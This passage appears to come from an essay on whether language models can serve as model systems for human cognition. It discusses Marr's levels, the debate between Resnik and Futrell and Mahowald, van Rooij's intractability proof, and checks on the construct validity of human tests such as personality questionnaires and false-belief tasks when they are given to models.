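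Lin (2025) proposes in *From Prompts to Constructs* that researchers should provide more evidence for more ambitious claims. Someone who uses a model to sort texts may only have to check its accuracy, but someone who says that a model simulates anxiety needs much more than the output "I am anxious". By this standard, one well-understood model could be enough to refute a claim that something is necessary for a cognitive ability. To show that people use the same mechanism as a model, researchers would also need evidence from people.

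### Marr's three levels

Comparisons between models and people often rely on three levels of analysis that the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished in 1982. The computational level covers what a system works out and why, the algorithmic level covers the steps and representations it uses, and the implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

In the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. One program finds the eighth number, 21, by working forwards and remembering the last two numbers, which takes 6 additions. Another works backwards, finding the seventh and sixth numbers separately, each from the two before it, and repeats so much work that it needs 20 additions. The programs do the same thing at the computational level but differ at the algorithmic level, and either could run on a phone or a supercomputer.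 They also differ in speed, since finding the thirtieth number takes the first program 28 additions and the second 832,039. Psychologists often measure how long people take to do something because the time can be evidence of how they do it.

In *Are Language Models Models?*, Resnik (2026) uses Marr's levels to argue against Futrell and Mahowald's description of language models as "model systems". Resnik holds that a model must have parts and relationships that correspond to those of the thing it models. The implementational level needs little discussion, because the engineers who developed today's networks largely stopped trying to imitate the brain.

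At the algorithmic level, Futrell and Mahowald rely on convergence, the idea that systems solving the same hard problem tend to arrive at similar mechanisms. Resnik replies that using language involves several very different problems, and that convergence often fails even when systems solve the same problem. For example, sharks find prey by sensing electric fields, while dolphins use echoes. Medical researchers study influenza in ferrets because they already know that ferrets' lungs resemble ours, but nobody has comparable evidence about language models.

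Resnik also imagines two aliens who read nearly everything people have written, become brilliant conversationalists and let scientists examine their brains. The scientists would have no particular reason to expect those brains to work like ours. Resnik uses the term "argument from amazingness" for the opposite assumption, that a system that does something so human so well must be doing it in a human way.

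Resnik accepts that models may approximate many facts about language at the computational level, but researchers would still have to explain how the brain's specialised parts produce those facts in real time. Evolution adapts whatever parts are available, so Resnik doubts that one elegant principle, such as predicting the next word, will account for all of them.

Resnik is happy to use language models as tools. Mario Giulianelli and colleagues, for example, had models generate possible continuations of a sentence to estimate what a reader might expect. The continuations only have to be plausible for this purpose, regardless of how the model produces them.

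Futrell and Mahowald answer with a story about scientists who study how dolphins catch prey and suddenly receive some sharks that are easy to examine. The scientists would have to reconsider what hunting requires and ask whether a more abstract description covers both animals. They could also find out whether the animals' different mechanisms lead to different behaviour. Futrell and Mahowald would study the aliens for the same reasons.

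Language models can show that a cognitive ability doesn't require a particular mechanism, even if models and people haven't converged on similar mechanisms. Without that convergence, they can't show how people use the mechanism, just as studying sharks can show that hunting doesn't require echoes but not how dolphins interpret them. This argument is therefore a good defence of studying language models, but a weaker defence of calling them model systems for human cognition.

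Resnik still disagrees with Futrell and Mahowald about how much similarity to expect between models and the brain. Futrell and Mahowald think that people process sounds, grammar and meaning together more than Resnik's division into separate problems suggests, and that similarities between artificial networks and the visual system make convergence plausible for language too. They treat a mechanism found in a model as a strong hypothesis about the brain. Resnik first wants independent evidence that the mechanism is shared, as there was for ferrets. Both sides would accept that only research on people can confirm the hypothesis, so they disagree largely about which hypotheses deserve scientists' time. The reading studies give each side some support. Attention in transformers resembles human memory retrieval in some ways, but surprisal does not explain why readers look back.

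Marr's levels can also make it too easy to dismiss networks. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that a network might be just one way to implement the rules and symbols of a classical theory. If that were so, and psychologists could ignore how a mind is implemented, they could ignore networks altogether. *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (2024) objects to dismissing networks this way, because whether a network merely implements a classical theory or is a rival to it depends on what the network does.

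### Decoys

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, go further than Resnik. They call today's AI systems "decoys" and argue that treating them as minds gives us a distorted picture of our own thinking.

Part of their case is a mathematical proof about an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect perfect examples of what people do in different situations. Dr Ingenia wants to use them to find a program A, below a certain size, that satisfies

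P(A(s) is in Bₛ) ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε,

where s is a randomly chosen situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ contains those that people might show in s, and ε is a small margin. The program therefore only has to do slightly better than guessing.

Van Rooij and colleagues prove that no practical method can guarantee even this. Such a method could also distinguish data that some small program predicts perfectly from data that no small program predicts better than chance. Computer scientists already knew that problem to be intractable, meaning that the time needed grows too fast for any method to be practical on large cases. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades will fail to capture human behaviour "even approximately".

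That conclusion is stronger than the proof supports. The proof rules out a method that works for every possible pattern of behaviour, but human behaviour is one particular pattern and may be much easier to learn than the worst case. Children learn to behave like the people around them within a few years, perhaps with the help of innate knowledge, and language models already predict people's words far better than chance. These successes do not contradict the proof, because it concerns how difficulty grows as situations become more complex. However, the proof cannot be used to judge how closely a given model resembles people.

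The warning about distortion doesn't depend on the proof. Van Rooij and colleagues coin "makeism" for the view that building a mind is possible and would be enough to explain it. Neuroscientists reasoned similarly when they took the success of networks trained to predict words as evidence that prediction is the brain's main task in understanding language.

Van Rooij and colleagues would rather use the idea of computation to test theories, which doesn't require building anything. Suppose a theory says that people check every combination of 50 beliefs before accepting a new one. That would take more than a quadrillion checks, so the theory can't be right as it stands.

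Researchers have also used networks to explore what a theory implies. Guest and Martin (2025), in *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism*, contrast researchers before about 2010, who had this goal, with later researchers, who value prediction for its own sake. This is only a tendency, and some recent researchers still work in the older way. William Timkey and Tal Linzen, for instance, limited a network to one attention head to test an idea about human memory.

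### Checking what a test measures

Several proposals would help to judge whether a test measures the same thing in models as in people. Freiesleben recommends applying Cronbach and Meehl's account by writing down a network of linked predictions before designing any test. For example, good reasoning should go with good working memory but be largely unrelated to emotional intelligence. Researchers would then test many models on all three and check whether the scores show the predicted pattern. If models that scored well on reasoning scored poorly on working memory, researchers would have to doubt either the tests or the network, and Freiesleben would usually doubt the tests first.

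Predictions about which tests should *not* correlate are especially important for language models, because scores on two tests can correlate strongly just because larger models do better on both. This may have happened with Kosinski's two kinds of false-belief story. Comparing models of similar size and training would be a fairer check.

Researchers can also check for differential construct validity, which means that a test measures a construct in people but something else in models. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a personality questionnaire. It asks people to rate their agreement with statements such as "I am outgoing" and "I am quiet" from 1 to 5. The second rating is reversed, so a model that strongly agrees with both scores 5 and 1, an average of 3. Human averages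 on the questionnaire's five traits range from 2.89 to 3.66. A model that agrees with everything could therefore seem to have an ordinary human personality, and some models appear to answer this way.

To detect this, researchers can describe the answer to each question as

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ,

where ξ is how extraverted the test-taker is, λᵢ is how strongly that affects the answer to question i, αᵢ is a constant and εᵢ is random variation. They estimate these numbers separately for people and for models. Before any reversing, λ is positive for "I am outgoing" and negative for "I am quiet" in people. Among models that differ mainly in how readily they agree, both ratings would rise together, which shows that the test is measuring agreeableness to the question rather than extraversion.

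People's and models' scores are not comparable if the numbers differ, and even if the numbers match, the scores might come from different mechanisms. The check also requires a sample of models, and it is unclear what would make that sample representative. A public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many were variants of the same few.

Karimi-Malekabadi, Abdurahman and colleagues (2026), in *Theory Trace Card*, ask researchers to state their theory of an ability on a short form. One of their examples is a test of empathy in which a model names the emotion in a description of someone's situation. Psychologists usually distinguish recognising sadness from caring about the sad person, and the form would show that the test covers only the first. They also filled in a card for Kosinski's study:

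| Part of the card | Entry for Kosinski's false-belief test |
|---|---|
| Theory | Theory of mind includes tracking beliefs and tracking emotions (Kosinski did not state this division) |
| Components tested | Tracking beliefs |
| Task and scoring | Predict a character's belief or action; every question about a story, including the controls, must be right |
| Conclusions and limits | Supports a claim about tracking beliefs in short texts; does not cover cues such as gaze, and may be culturally biased |

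The card makes it harder to present a score on false-belief stories as evidence of theory of mind in general. Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues acknowledge that the card can't show whether the stated theory is right, or stop readers from seeing a model as more human than it is.

### Should models take human tests at all?

Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using human tests to measure human-like traits in AI. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. They want researchers to identify traits on which models actually differ and design tests for those traits, some of which may have no human equivalent.

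This is sensible advice for someone deciding whether to trust a model with legal work, because a high score on a bar exam may predict much less about a model than about a law graduate. But if researchers gave models only tests designed for machines, they would lose many of the comparisons that can teach them about people. Nobody would have found the effect of "thinks" in GPT-3 without giving it a false-belief test. Sühr and colleagues accept that comparing models with people on human tests can be informative, but they object to treating the scores as measurements of a human trait without first checking that the test works the same way for both.

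### Which checks would reveal a redefinition

Mark Runco has proposed adding authenticity and intentionality to the definition of creativity. In Freiesleben's network, this change would appear as new links between creativity and those two constructs. Freiesleben says that revising the network amounts to revising the meaning of the construct, but researchers can see the revision only if they keep the old network for comparison. Freiesleben also allows that reasoning in models may eventually need a different network from reasoning in people, in which case the word "reasoning" would cover two constructs.

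A check for differential construct validity would not detect Runco's change to the definition of creativity. The check compares how people and models answer test questions, and those answers stay the same when the definition changes. It could reveal a separate problem, which is that an existing test measures different things in people and models.

Theory Trace Cards would show the change if researchers had filled in one before it and another after it. The cards' designers also allow people to fill them in for old studies, but someone who has already seen the results could choose a theory that fits them. A card dated before the test would help show whether researchers stated their criterion in advance, which is the first of the three questions for telling sharpening from redefinition.

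Cards for Kosinski's stories and for the later test with fruit and films would have different entries under "Theory". The first entry would require a model to track beliefs, and the second would require it to combine beliefs, desires and costs consistently. Readers could see from the cards that the standard for theory of mind had changed, but not whether people meet the new standard.
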